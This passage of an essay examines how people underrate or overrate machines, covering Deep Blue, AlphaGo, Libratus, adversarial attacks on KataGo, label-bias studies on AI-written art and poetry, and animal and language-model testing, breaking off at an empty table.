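*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most experts expected Garry Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the May 1997 rematch in New York. By the Elo formula, that put Deep Blue at least 120 points below him. But in the 15 months since the first match, IBM had doubled the machine's speed and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full-time on its chess. Deep Blue won 3½–2½. If 40% of games were draws, a player who should average four points out of six would still score 2½ or less about 8% of the time. The experts had therefore probably underrated Deep Blue, but six games are too few to tell by how much.

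Kasparov won the first game. Near the end, when Deep Blue was already losing, a bug caused it to make a bizarre move that hastened its defeat. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, told Foo (*Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, 2014) that the program had been about to play the move that would hold out longest, but switched at the last second to a random one. Boyd repeats a popular account by the forecaster Nate Silver, in which Kasparov took the random move as a sign of superior intelligence and lost his confidence.

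Campbell was in a position to know about the bug, but he presented its effect on Kasparov only as a theory. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic behind the move. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard reported that Kasparov called the theory ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. Kasparov had an obvious reason to deny it, but accounts from 1997 support him. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that Deep Blue's play in the first game had exactly matched Kasparov's expectations, and Kasparov himself traced his troubles to the second game.

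In that game, Deep Blue could have won two pawns, but only by allowing Kasparov to become active. Instead it made a quiet bishop move that left him with almost nothing to do. Kasparov was used to setting traps of this kind for computers, and they had always taken the material. Chabris writes in *Brave New Chess World* that the game shocked even Deep Blue's developers. Kasparov suggested that a human might have intervened. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's more ordinary explanation, Deep Blue was first going to win the pawns, found a problem with this, and then spent about 15 minutes, instead of its usual three, finding a better move.

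Kasparov resigned because he thought his position was hopeless. Chess players on the internet soon found that one of Deep Blue's last moves had been a mistake that probably allowed him to draw by repeatedly checking its king. When his team told him the next day, he agreed that he had missed a draw. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, he explained that he had "trusted the machine's calculations" and assumed that it wouldn't have overlooked such a line.

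His reasoning resembled Rowe's argument about the fawn, except that he relied on the machine's ability to spot what was there instead of his own. He assumed that Deep Blue would have found and prevented any draw. That was a good argument about anything within a few moves, where the computer missed very little. But the draw was slightly deeper than Deep Blue could search, while the benefits of the bishop move were within its range. Greengard wondered how something could "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game". Chess programmers weren't puzzled, because both moves followed from how far ahead the machine could search.

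Campbell was therefore probably right that Kasparov came to overrate Deep Blue, but wrong about the cause. If Kasparov had drawn the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. The other results might have changed too, since he wrote that he never recovered from that game. He lost the sixth game in 19 moves after choosing a line that, as The Spectator (1997) pointed out, he had dismissed in print.

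Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, may have made the same mistake. In October 2002 he resigned the sixth game of a match against the program Deep Fritz, but later analysis suggested that the program probably couldn't have forced a win. The match ended 4–4. Players sometimes resign too early against people too, so two cases aren't enough to conclude that they do it more often against computers.

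### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game has far more possible moves than chess. Soon after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". David Fotland, who had written one of the best Go programs, told the same newspaper that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

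Hut was wrong by about 80 years, but programs remained weak for a long time. Even in 2014 the program Crazy Stone lost a match to a strong German amateur, although it won the first game. Fotland's objection to brute force was largely right, but it didn't rule out other methods. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, succeeded by using neural networks to pick out the few moves worth examining and to judge the positions they led to. The networks learned from human games and from games that AlphaGo played against itself.

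In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016 and arranged a match for March against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee said he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He was confident of winning "at least this time", which suggests he expected computers to overtake him eventually. The day before the match, after hearing more about how AlphaGo worked, he was less sure of winning every game.

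AlphaGo won 4–1, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. If Lee had really had an 80% chance of winning each game, he would have had less than a 1% chance of winning at most one. This was a much clearer misjudgement than the experts' forecast for Kasparov. Lee had only the games against Fan Hui to go on, and he may well have been right about the program that played them. But AlphaGo had improved in the five months since then. Like the Qianlong emperor with Britain, Lee had little idea how fast his opponent was growing stronger.

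AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to one commentator on the English-language broadcast and surprised the other, the leading professional Michael Redmond. The move placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which most professionals would have considered too high at that stage. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, who was watching, came to think the move was beautiful and said that it wasn't a human move. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it about once in 10,000. The move proved strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

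An unlikely move by a much stronger player usually turns out to be good, as in the thought experiment about Deep Blue and RandomBlue, but not always. In the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo failed to predict his 78th move and answered it badly. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% after the mistake and did not detect the problem until several moves later. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have been wrong to trust the ones it made after Lee's 78th.

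Professionals began to study with Go programs and copy their moves. For example, they started invading the corners very early in the game, which teachers had long discouraged. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo appeared, and players tried more new moves. A Go program graded the moves, so players who imitated programs were likely to get better grades. But the program also evaluated moves much more accurately than any person could, so the improvement was probably real.

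Lee retired in November 2019. He explained that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated".

### Libratus

Poker players can't see one another's cards, so a program has to bluff and deal with bluffs. In 2015 four professionals finished ahead of Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon University program, after 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In January 2017 the university's next program, Libratus, played four professionals at a casino in Pittsburgh. Betting sites offered odds of about 4 to 1 against it, which implies a 20% chance of winning.

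The poker program Libratus won by about $1.8 million in chips over 120,000 hands, far too many for luck to be a likely explanation. Jimmy Chou, one of its professional opponents, said during the match that he and his teammates had underestimated it at first. The players compared notes in the evenings and looked for weaknesses to exploit the next day. Overnight, a supercomputer worked on the gaps in Libratus's strategy that their bets had exposed, so the program kept improving during the match.

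### Amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs

By the time Lee retired, hardly anyone expected a person to beat a leading Go program again. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program much stronger than any professional.

Their first successful method led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game and gave the attacker the win under scoring rules designed for computers. Go players fairly objected that a human referee would have given KataGo the win.

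The researchers then found a method that worked under ordinary rules. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses so many stones that it loses the game. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The method could still succeed when KataGo used 10 million search steps before every move.

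Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program. No set of Elo ratings can describe this, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals would easily beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Rating differences predict results only among opponents who play in roughly the usual way.

People could use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it by studying the attacker's games. He then won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help, and also beat other superhuman programs. A person who had lost to the ring trick once or twice would probably watch for it, but KataGo didn't learn from one game to the next.

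KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to the program's training, which helped but did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained a new attacker against the version of KataGo from May 2024. The attacker used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 search visits per move, far more than it needs to outplay professionals. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. These defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat all of them.

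### Before and after defeat

Kasparov, Lee and the poker professionals all underrated a machine shortly before it beat them, and all had good evidence about an older one. Kasparov had beaten the Deep Blue of 1996, Lee had seen AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, and professionals had beaten Claudico. Their main mistake was underestimating how much the machines had improved since then. Self-flattery may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, since gamblers with no reputation to protect also bet against Libratus.

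These famous defeats make underrating machines look more common than it was. Levy in 1978 and Kasparov in 1996 were both confident, and both won. Someone who always backed the best human would have been right for decades and then wrong at the first defeat, which is the match people remember. Some AI researchers, including McCarthy and Herbert Simon, overrated machines when predicting further ahead.

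There is less evidence that people overrate machines after losing to them. The main examples are Kasparov's resignation, perhaps Kramnik's, and the widespread belief that no human could beat a leading Go program. Some observers also read too much into Deep Blue's victory. A commentator in the Washington Examiner called the second game a lightning flash that "shows us the terrors to come", although the machine could only play chess.

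But trusting the stronger player was usually sensible. Go professionals improved by copying moves they would once have called mistakes. People went wrong when they assumed that a machine better in almost every position must be better in all of them. An exception can stay hidden for a long time because normal play may never reach the position that exposes it. Programs of AlphaGo's type had been beating top professionals for six years before Wang and his colleagues found the ring trick, and they needed a program trained solely to find it.

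## How the wish to feel special affects judgement of machines

Many people lose some standing when a machine outthinks them, and Alan Turing suspected that this affected their opinions about whether machines could think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he answered nine objections to the idea. The one he called "heads in the sand" was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so it was better to believe that machines never could think. Turing admitted that hardly anyone put it so openly, but he thought it influenced most people who considered the subject. He thought it was probably strongest among intellectuals, because they valued thinking more than others did and were more likely to base human superiority on it. He saw no need to refute the objection and suggested that people who held it needed consolation instead.

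In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, Sigmund Freud (1920) described three blows to human pride in the history of science. Copernicus showed that the Earth wasn't the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans were related to other animals, and psychoanalysis taught people that they weren't in full control of their own minds. Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* traces the pairing of Copernicus and Darwin to an earlier eulogy for Darwin by the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond. The historian Bruce Mazlish later added intelligent machines as a fourth blow.

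Freud used his list of blows to human pride to explain why so many people rejected psychoanalysis. He argued that they resisted it because it was the third blow and hurt the most. This explanation was too convenient, because he could have used it to dismiss any critic, including the many who thought he lacked evidence. Anyone who says that sceptics about AI are just protecting their egos has the same problem, unless they can say what a sceptic with no ego to protect would do differently.

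A testable version of the idea is that people rate a machine's ability lower, or redefine the ability, when their own standing is at stake. If so, people should give the same piece of work a lower mark for ability when they think a machine did it. The difference should be largest among those with the most to lose, and shrink or disappear when nobody's standing is at stake.

Turing also offered an explanation for some of the doubts about machines that does not depend on pride. People told him that a machine would never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, nearly all of them ugly and useless for anything but one narrow purpose.

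### Judging cleverer people

Psychologists studied how people judge others who outdo them long before they studied reactions to AI. In the best-known work, *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test and asked them how well they had done compared with their classmates. On average, the 17 weakest students did better than about 10% of the class but thought they had done better than 61%.

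Four to six weeks later, these students and the 19 strongest came back to grade five of their classmates' tests. They knew that the five tests reflected the range of scores in the class. They then looked back at their own tests and estimated their rank again. The strongest students raised their estimates, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did. The weakest students didn't lower theirs, although they had just seen better answers than their own.

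This could be vanity, but Kruger and Dunning preferred to explain it by a lack of knowledge. Students who don't know a rule of grammar will get the question wrong, and will also mark a classmate's correct answer as a mistake. The weakest students' marks had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the strongest students. So people can fail to recognise superior work simply because they don't know enough to check it. They could also accept bad work as good for the same reason, so we can't reliably predict from this lack of knowledge whether they will overrate or underrate a machine.

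Critics think that much of the famous pattern is a statistical artefact. In another of Kruger and Dunning's tests, 45 students answered questions on logic. On average, they put their reasoning ability at the 66th percentile, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their scores. If every student had guessed 66, the bottom quarter, who scored at the 12th percentile, would have overestimated themselves by 54 points, and the top quarter, who scored at the 86th, would have underestimated themselves by 20. The actual figures were 56 and 12. Most of the result would therefore appear even if the students had no idea how they compared with each other and all assumed they were a bit above average.

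Regression to the mean explains part of this. When two measures are only loosely related, people with extreme scores on one tend to have less extreme scores on the other. Kruger and Dunning replied that regression alone would make the errors at the top and bottom equally large. That is correct, but regression combined with a general tendency to feel above average makes them unequal. The Psychologist describes a related objection by Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala, who point out that the typical study uses the same test score both to sort people by skill and to measure how far they misjudged that skill.

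In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) used methods that avoid this artefact to compare how 929 adults rated their own intelligence with how they scored on a difficult test of visual puzzles. If low ability makes people bad at judging themselves, low scorers' errors should be more scattered than other people's, and a graph of self-ratings against scores should curve. Gignac and Zajenkowski found neither, and concluded that the effect may be much smaller than earlier studies reported. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) replies that the finding about scatter probably resulted from how they recoded the participants' answers.

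The criticism is less of a problem for the grading exercise, because the weak students were judging other people's work. But only 36 students took part, 17 of them in the weaker group, so Kruger and Dunning could easily have missed a modest change in how the weaker students rated themselves.

In 1997 Mark Alicke and his colleagues found that people can also overestimate the ability of someone who beats them. In their experiments, summarised in Locke's *Interpersonal Moderators of the Effects of Upward Comparisons on Ability Judgments*, a person working for the researchers outperformed each participant on a test of "perceptual intelligence". The participants rated this person's ability higher than neutral observers did. Alicke's team called this the genius effect and argued that it protects people's self-image, because losing to a genius is no disgrace and the loser can still be above average.

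*The Genius Effect* disputed the motive. It reported that people also exaggerate the ability of someone they have beaten, which does much less for their own pride. It argued that people simply judge others by comparison with themselves, so someone who thinks they are good at a task concludes that whoever beats them must be very good. Consistent with this, people in a later experiment who lost at something they thought they were bad at rated the winner lower than observers did.

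The people whose success bothers us are also not usually strangers in a laboratory. Locke asked 131 students to fill in a form whenever they noticed that someone had outdone them, up to ten times each. In 18.9% of cases, the student still rated their own ability higher than the other person's. This was more common when the student disliked the person or saw them as a rival. Dislike was mostly associated with rating the other person lower, and rivalry with rating oneself higher.

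If people treat machines similarly, pride could lead them to either underrate or overrate a machine. An illustrator competing with an image generator for commissions might insist that it isn't any good. Someone who loses to a chess program has nothing to gain by calling it mediocre, and may prefer to call it unbeatable.

### What people value after reading about AI

When AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing the news often became defensive and changed the subject to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested this. They listed 20 human attributes. AI shared ten of them, such as using logic, remembering things and recognising faces, while the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans. About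 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Contrary to Santoro and Monin's prediction, people didn't downgrade the attributes they shared with AI. Those who had just read about AI considered logic as essential to being human as those who had read about trees did.

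The finding is weaker evidence of wounded pride than it first appears. If people were redefining humanity to remain superior to machines, they would have had good reason to play down logic. They may instead have been answering a slightly different question, about how humans differ from machines. Someone who has been thinking about cats will probably mention barking when asked what makes a dog a dog, without feeling threatened by cats. The participants in these experiments also did not rate what the machines could do.

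In a preliminary survey, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were at each of 20 attributes. On average, they rated humans as more capable at all of them, including "doing computations", although pocket calculators were better at arithmetic than almost everyone by the 1970s. Some respondents may have interpreted "computations" more broadly, or thought that a machine only computes when a person tells it to. But the answer is hard to explain without some tendency to underrate machines, whether from pride or something else.

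Participants in these experiments read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. Santoro and Monin have since wondered whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

Feeling threatened doesn't always make people hostile. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched a video arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Those who heard that robots could have minds rated them a bigger threat to human distinctiveness (5.06 on average, against 4.08). Yet they also expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff, and were more interested in having a robot companion.

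People's reactions can also depend on how different the machine is from humans. PsyPost describes experiments in which people who saw an emotional, dancing robot came to see other people as colder and more mechanical. When the researchers said the robot also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, participants instead saw people as more human. An experiment about a robot waiter or a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react to a superintelligence.

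### The same poem with a different label

A more direct test is to show everyone the same work and change only what they are told about who made it, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label. In *Defending humankind*, Millet and colleagues (2023) did this with art in four experiments with 1,708 participants. People liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when they thought an AI had made it.

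*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by the management researchers Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports the largest set of tests on writing, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants rated a piece 6.2% lower on average when told that an AI had written it, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. On a seven-point scale, that would lower a rating of 5 to about 4.7. One experiment used prizewinning short stories written by people. Readers lowered their ratings by almost exactly the same amount whether they were told that an AI had written the stories or that a person had written them with an AI's help.

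*Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early version of the paper by Raj, Berg and Seamans, found a penalty for emotional poems but no meaningful one for short stories. The researchers later described the AI as more human, or as a tool used by a person, but neither description reliably reduced the penalty.

For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT for poems in the style of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, and used the first ones it produced. In their first experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell these from the poets' own work and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In the second, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. They gave lower ratings to poems they thought were by an AI, even though they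 rated the AI's poems higher than the poets' own.

Readers preferred the machine's poems when they judged the words alone, but rated them lower once they knew a machine had written them. This is probably the best evidence that the AI label distorts people's judgement. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT is a better poet than Dickinson. Porter and Machery suggest that their participants, most of whom rarely read poetry, liked the AI's poems because they were easier to understand.

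The penalty also seems to appear mostly in what people say, and less in what they do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of an acclaimed author, Jason Brown. Half were left to assume that Brown had written it, and half were told that ChatGPT had. The second group rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, which puts its average rating at about the 39th percentile of the first group's ratings. Part of this gap may reflect Brown's reputation.

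The participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. These were real offers, and the two groups' averages differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Even the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing offered about as much for the AI's story, although they rated it half a standard deviation lower. They may have wanted to know what happened next regardless of who wrote it. Still, if people truly thought the story was worse, it is odd that they didn't offer less for it.

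The penalty for work labelled as AI-made does not by itself show wounded pride. In the experiments by Raj and his colleagues, the ratings tracked how authentic readers found the writing, and the label made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for this. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), which reviews this research, also mentions moral disgust. Neither perceived authenticity nor disgust is a judgement of ability. A reader can find a machine's poem about grief hollow because nobody was grieving, while admitting that it is very well written. Language models, which have no human pride to protect, also rate articles lower when told that the author used AI, although they may have learned this from human writing.

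The hypothesis also predicts that people with more at stake will mark AI work down more. Millet and colleagues found this among people who believed that only humans can be creative. But that belief alone would require them to rate AI art as less creative, whether or not they felt threatened. Raj and his colleagues found no consistent differences between demographic groups, or between people who knew AI tools well and those who didn't. A better test would be to compare professional poets with people who don't care about poetry. The experiments show a small and fairly reliable prejudice against work labeled as AI-made, but only weak evidence that pride is the cause.

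### Chess after Deep Blue

People can also protect their standing by admitting that a machine did something and then deciding that the task never took much intelligence. This is usually called the *AI effect*, although Santoro and Monin also use that name for their own finding. Turing noticed an early form of it. When someone claimed that only people could do a thing, and he described how a machine might do it, they tended to find the method "really rather base". Monin told Simmons that people responded to each new advance in AI by saying it wasn't real intelligence, only mimicry and pattern matching, and he pointed out that people also learn by imitation.

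The standard example is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, he told The New York Times: "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that Deep Blue could play chess without deep thought, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

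Hofstadter, like many AI scientists of Herbert Simon's time, had been wrong to treat chess as a test of general intelligence. Deep Blue passed that test but couldn't talk about poetry or even play draughts, so it would have been a mistake to insist that it was generally intelligent. Abandoning the test was the right response, though it would be easy to accuse Hofstadter of moving the goalposts.

When people reject a test that a machine has passed, they may be learning or making excuses, and what else they expected of such a machine helps to show which. If they expected something specific that the machine can't do, they have learned that the test was a bad one. They are probably making excuses if the only thing that has changed is that a machine passed. By this rule, Hofstadter was probably learning, since he had published his expectation 17 years earlier. "It's only pattern matching" is probably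 an excuse, because it describes how the machine works without identifying anything it fails to do.

The rule also applies to the AI proof of the Navier–Stokes result. Someone may now want to say that solving a Millennium problem takes less intelligence than people thought. That could be true, but they should be able to name an ability that they expected any solver to have and that the AI lacks. They should also say in advance what a machine would have to do to change their mind.

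People can learn honestly from evidence and still show a bias if they always revise their views in the same direction. Suppose someone decides that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought, and later decides the same about Go, translation and poetry. Each decision may be reasonable, but after three they should have expected the fourth. They have been overestimating how much general intelligence such tasks require, so they have probably also been overestimating how long machines will take to master them. Other surprises have gone in the opposite direction. Engineers trained language models to predict the next word of a text, which sounds like a narrow skill, but the models also learned to write programs and answer questions about law.

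Hofstadter later changed his mind again. In June 2022 he argued in The Economist that there was no understanding behind the nonsensical answers that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, gave to nonsensical questions. About a year later he said in an interview that newer systems had shaken some of his deepest beliefs, and he feared that AI would soon be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He had long said that he would find it degrading if machines could match human minds by simple means. That pride did not keep him a sceptic, which suggests that pride is less powerful than Turing suspected.

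### Whether believers flatter themselves

Pride could also lead people to expect too much of AI. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking website Pinboard, argued this in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He thought the idea of superintelligence appealed to clever people because it made cleverness the most powerful thing in the world. It also flattered programmers by making the future of humanity, and perhaps of the galaxy, depend on what they did.

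Much of the talk was about how little intelligence can achieve by itself. Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking's far greater intelligence wouldn't help him if the cat didn't want to go. In 1932 Australian soldiers used machine guns against emus to protect farmers' wheat, but the emus scattered and mostly escaped. Cegłowski also remembered a brilliant roommate who spent most of his time lying around, and saw no reason why a superintelligent machine must be ambitious.

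Cegłowski's Hawking example makes a fair point about minds that can't act on the world, but a mind that could pay someone to catch the cat would do better. The emu example supports his argument less than it seems to. The soldiers had only two machine guns and gave up within weeks, but people had already wiped out the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island in the early nineteenth century. Humans have much more power over emus than the reverse, in large part because humans are more intelligent.

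His charge of self-flattery is harder to dismiss. Turing blamed intellectuals' doubts on their high opinion of thought, but that opinion could also make them exaggerate what a thinking machine would be able to do. People who build AI also gain money and status if others believe the technology will be enormously powerful, so their motive to exaggerate is at least as strong as the poet's motive to believe that machines can't write.

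Most of the experimental evidence, however, concerns prejudice against machines. Psychologists have tested tens of thousands of people for it, mostly members of the public rating stories and pictures. Testing whether building AI makes people overrate it would be much harder, because researchers can't randomly assign people to found AI companies. People who already expect a great deal from AI are also more likely to work on it, so a survey showing that its builders are unusually optimistic wouldn't prove that their optimism came from feeling special about their work.

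Cegłowski accepted that judging an idea by the sort of people who believe it doesn't answer their arguments, but still thought it a sensible precaution. People sometimes have a flattering reason to believe something true, as Alfred Russel Wallace did when he denied that anyone lived on Mars.

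## Measuring other minds by the human one

Even without vanity, people can misjudge another mind by giving it a test that suits humans. Psychologists have often done this to animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal collected examples in *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016), including one from his own work with elephants.

In the mirror test, a researcher puts a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal looks at its reflection and then touches the mark, it probably knows the reflection is its own. Elephants failed an early version, but the mirror was much smaller than an elephant and stood on the ground outside the cage, so they probably saw little more than legs behind bars. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about 2.5 metres square, which they could walk up to and touch. One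 of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head.

The other two elephants ignored their marks, but they may still have recognised themselves. As Millière and Rathkopf note, an animal can fail the mirror test because it doesn't want to remove the mark. Elephants regularly cover themselves in mud, so a little paint may not bother them.

Gibbons had a similar problem with their hands. They seemed less intelligent than other apes because they did badly at pulling in food with strings that lay flat on the floor. Their long, hooked fingers are good for swinging from branches but bad for picking up things that lie flat. When Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height in the 1960s, the gibbons quickly solved the task.

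A test can also make an animal look cleverer than it is. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner moved slightly as the taps reached the right number, and that the horse usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer.

Even after a fair test, people may compare the animal with an idealised human. This is again Buckner's anthropofabulation, which also includes defining a mental ability by how humans exercise it. Someone might deny that an ape plans ahead because it doesn't consciously weigh its options. Many humans would fail that standard too, since people don't consciously weigh their options every time they go out to buy milk.

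### Abilities that a test can miss

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what a system does on a given test, from *competence*, what it can do under suitable conditions. The horse Clever Hans performed well on arithmetic tests but had no competence in arithmetic. The elephant Happy may have been able to recognise herself in a mirror long before she was tested with one that was big enough.

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply this distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that does well used some shortcut, but when a model does badly, they usually conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as human. But anyone who questions only the successes will tend to underrate the models.

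*Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability being tested. A model can also fail because the test requires some other ability. To find out whether a model knows grammar, a researcher could ask it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, and tell it to answer 1 or 2. But a model could follow the rule in its own writing without being good at answering questions about it. Hu and Frank (2024) instead checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, and models often scored better this way.

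A model may also need more computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built one that can run for a variable number of steps before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few steps the model ranked "jars" higher for the blank, but after more steps it ranked "glow sticks" higher, which is correct. A researcher who had stopped it early would have underestimated it.

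Comparisons between language models and people are especially easy to get wrong. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested both on sentences with one clause inside another. In "The dogs that the boy near the cars likes are asleep", for example, "likes" has to agree with "boy", not "cars", and "are" with "dogs". People did better than the models on difficult sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no preparation.

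Andrew Lampinen (2023) gave the models a few examples before the test, and they then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had been given. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. They seem to have learned the task during the experiment, though the original comparison had made them look naturally good at it.

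A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. Webb and colleagues (2023) gave language models letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. The models matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then changed the order of the alphabet. In an alphabet that starts D, K, A, R, F, for instance, the same rule turns DKA into DKF. People's scores stayed high while the models' scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

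Webb's team replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which language models did badly unless they could run code. They reported that a version of GPT-4 with this ability could solve the altered puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but find this less of an obstacle because they can look back at the new alphabet as they go.

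Lewis and Mitchell showed that the models' success depended on a familiar alphabet, which matters to anyone who has to use such a model without extra tools. But the failure didn't show that the models couldn't detect the analogy. Anyone can excuse a failure by imagining conditions under which the system would have succeeded. Webb's team had a better argument because they named the obstacle, removed it and checked whether the model then succeeded.

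### Methods that aren't human

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise people who discount a model's success because it works differently from a human. They call this *mechanistic chauvinism*. A model can add if its method works for any numbers, even if no person has ever used that method. A model that had memorised a long list of sums couldn't add, because it would fail on any sum not on the list.

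Humans are the only beings that indisputably think in language, and language models learned from human writing, so someone could object that there is no other standard to measure the models against. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not a list of requirements. A researcher might look for something like human short-term memory in a model, find a mechanism that does part of the same job differently, and revise the idea of memory to fit. If the definition of memory included brain cells, no experiment could show that a computer had it.

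Moving away from human categories seems the right approach for research. It may be less helpful to the public, because the further researchers move from those categories, the harder it will be to explain what a model can do.

### Whether the human range is narrow

Using humans as the standard may also distort how far apart different minds seem. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because we deal socially only with other people. He preferred a scale that puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the last two very close together and a lot of space to the right. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius. Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and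 objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine might cross the human range quickly, because a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" from a less parochial point of view (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). Scott Alexander's essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an example. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, people might expect it to match an ordinary person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. But if the human range is tiny, it could match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day, leaving almost no time for a slightly dim machine to serve as a warning.

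Yudkowsky makes two separate claims with his diagram, that there is a lot of room above humans and that humans occupy very little of the scale. Chess supports the first claim. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program's rating passed the best human's in 2006, at about 2,900, and had reached 3,558 by 2020.

But chess contradicts the second claim. AI Impacts puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about the level of a human beginner, so programs spent 49 years in the human range and almost no time below it. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years for draughts, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 for Go. The table adds three tasks for which the studies covered only part of the range.

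| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
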